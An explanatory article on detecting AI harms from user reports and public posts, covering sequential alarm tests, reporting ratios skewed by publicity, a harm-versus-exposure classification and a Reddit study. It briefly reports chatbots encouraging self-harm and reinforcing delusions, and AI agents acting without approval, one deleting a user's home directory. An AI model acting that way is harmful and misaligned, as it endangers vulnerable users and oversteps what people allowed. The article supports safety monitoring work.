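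One version of the method treats the evidence as a series of bets against the idea that teenagers send 20% of reports or fewer. This simplified example uses a fixed stake:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply it by 1.4 for each report from a teenager and by 0.9 for each report from anyone else.
3. Raise an alarm if the score reaches a limit chosen in advance.

If teenagers send exactly 20% of reports, the bet is fair: 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If they send 40%, the score roughly doubles with every ten reports. The limit depends on how many groups the administrator watches and the acceptable risk of a false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% risk overall, the limit is 29 ÷ 0.1 = 290, which the score would reach after about 80 reports if teenagers send 40% of them. The full method adjusts the stake as reports come in.

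Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the factor. It would have done so between late February and late April 2021, before studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. But the researchers knew which side effect to look for, and they had to use separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated. A chatbot company may not know its users' ages, and an outside body will know even less about those users.

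An alarm shows only that a group is overrepresented among reports. Teenagers, for example, may be overrepresented because they report more readily than adults. Dai and colleagues give a simple correction. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its ratio of reports to harms is at most b times the average, then its true risk is at least β ÷ b times the average. A group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports, which reports at most 1.25 times as readily as average, has at least 1.4 times the average risk. But nobody can determine b from the reports alone.

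The method also assumes that reports arrive independently. A campaign in which hundreds of people send the same complaint breaks that assumption, much as "review bombing" distorts a restaurant's ratings. And a developer can ignore the result. After Mozilla, a non-profit, collected reports of harmful YouTube recommendations, YouTube commented publicly but never said whether they had led to any changes.

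### A reporting ratio, and what publicity does to it

Drug-safety analysts often have no reliable count of how many people took a drug, so they compare the mix of complaints about different drugs. The same sum works for AI models. Suppose a database holds these reports:

| | Reinforced delusions | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 600 | 5% |
| Other models | 90 | 6,000 | 1.5% |

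The ratio is 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3. With so few reports about delusions, a long-run ratio anywhere from about 2.2 to 5 could produce that figure by chance. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, and an analyst should look more closely at model A.

But the ratio doesn't mean that model A is 3.3 times as likely to reinforce a delusion. Suppose it had originally drawn 579 reports, nine of them (1.6%) about delusions, almost the same share as for other models. A newspaper then publishes a story about a man whose delusions model A encouraged, and 21 people who had similar experiences months earlier recognise what happened and report it. Model A now has 30 such reports out of 600, and the ratio has gone from 1.04 to 3.3 although the model hasn't changed.

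In this example, publicity made affected users more than three times as likely to report. By the logic of the β ÷ b rule, dividing the ratio of 3.3 by the 3.3-fold rise in reporting gives 1, which is no evidence of extra risk. The ratio can also rise when an unrelated problem is fixed. If engineers fixed a billing fault behind 300 of model A's other reports, 30 of the remaining 300 would concern delusions, and anyone who later calculated the ratio from the database would get 6.7.

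An analyst can test the publicity explanation by recording when each conversation took place as well as when the report arrived. A burst of reports points to publicity if the conversations are old, and to a new fault if they took place after the last update. The company can also compare random samples of its own logs from before and after the update, because a newspaper story can't change how often harmful answers appear in old logs.

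### Separating harm from use and attention

The number of reports can rise because each use has become more dangerous, because people use the product more, or because they are more likely to report harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They first ask how many of a specific set of people or conversations exposed to a risk suffer a defined harm in a given period. They then estimate harm and exposure for two periods and place the result in one of four classes.

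| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the estimates are too uncertain, they call the trend unclassifiable, which was their verdict on AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

The framework's main example concerns conversations in which people in the United States sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. There were an estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. The framework classes this as "mitigating", even though 1.6 million more conversations went wrong.

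News coverage gave a very different impression. In the OECD's incident monitor, matching entries rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The estimates of millions are uncertain, though, and may well be too high. They apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot and to all conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI measured its failure rates on "challenging" ones. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for plausible errors, "mitigating" got a weight of only 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". Unlike a reporting channel, the framework can detect growth in use and harm that nobody reports. But it compares whole periods, so a bad update that a company withdraws after five days would not stand out in the yearly total.

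### Finding harms in social-media posts

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) looks for people who complain in public but may never contact the company. The researchers used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts made between January 2025 and June 2026. The model then sorted them into 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones, which it had built from the posts.

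The researchers checked the filter on 100 posts, half of them kept and half rejected. Precision was 70%, so about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it kept probably don't describe an AI harm. They report 97% recall on this evenly split sample, which implies that one of the 50 rejected posts did describe a harm. But the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it kept. If it was wrong about one in 50 of those, it missed roughly 100,000 posts, and the real recall is nearer 80%. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on a single missed post.

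The later sorting into categories did better, with 89.2% of 129 labels correct. However, many of the posts are minor, since 45% have a label for general frustration.

The study's great advantage is that it covers harms that don't fit a single company's reporting form. Posts about AI agents taking actions nobody had approved rose steeply in early 2026. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their home directory. People also described harm from AI they had not chosen to use, for example when doctors entered their details into a chatbot. In about 8,500 posts, people grieved over a lost or altered AI companion, a harm that Rowe and colleagues did not find in any of the expert lists they reviewed.

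Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers did not systematically test the method in other languages. They also left out comments and posts under 50 words. A company usually can't match a Reddit post to a conversation log or send its author a crisis line number. It could still run a similar search every week and compare the categories it finds with those in its own reports. A harm that is common on Reddit but missing from the company's queue suggests the form is discouraging people from reporting it.

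### Judging a reporting channel

A manager can judge a channel with five measures, but staff under pressure can make each one look better without helping anybody.

| Measure | How to game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first review of urgent cases | Open each report for a second, or stop calling slow cases urgent | Count the time to the first real decision, and include cases that turned out to be urgent later |
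| Missed urgent cases found by sampling | Define "urgent" narrowly, or sample the easiest reports | Have an outsider draw the sample and two people grade it separately |
| Planted test reports | Learn to recognise them and handle them specially | Vary the wording, sender and time of day |
| Share of reports leading to a change | Fix popular but trivial complaints | Count clusters instead of reports, and show severe ones separately |
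| Results by language | Combine small languages, or drop reports that software can't identify | Publish the number of reports behind each result, including unidentified ones |

Measured response times are especially easy to improve by overlooking urgent reports. If 50 urgent reports arrive and the team marks only the 30 most obvious ones as urgent, it can review all 30 within ten minutes and report an excellent result while the people who sent the other 20 wait. The manager would notice only by sampling the unmarked reports.

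The share of reports that lead to a change can mislead just as badly. If 900 of 1,000 reports complain that the chatbot sounds condescending, the company can add one line to the system prompt and claim that 90% of reports led to a change, even if it did nothing about the self-harm report.

Planted reports test the whole channel, including the night rota and the translation software. If a team handles 20 out of 20 correctly, it could still be failing up to 14% of the time. Handling 60 out of 60 correctly would bring that limit below 5%. Testing 20 languages that thoroughly takes 1,200 planted reports, or about 120 hours of reviewers' time at six minutes each, so a company might spread them over a year. One person who knows which reports are fake has to be on call during every test, to stop a reviewer from sending the police to an invented address.
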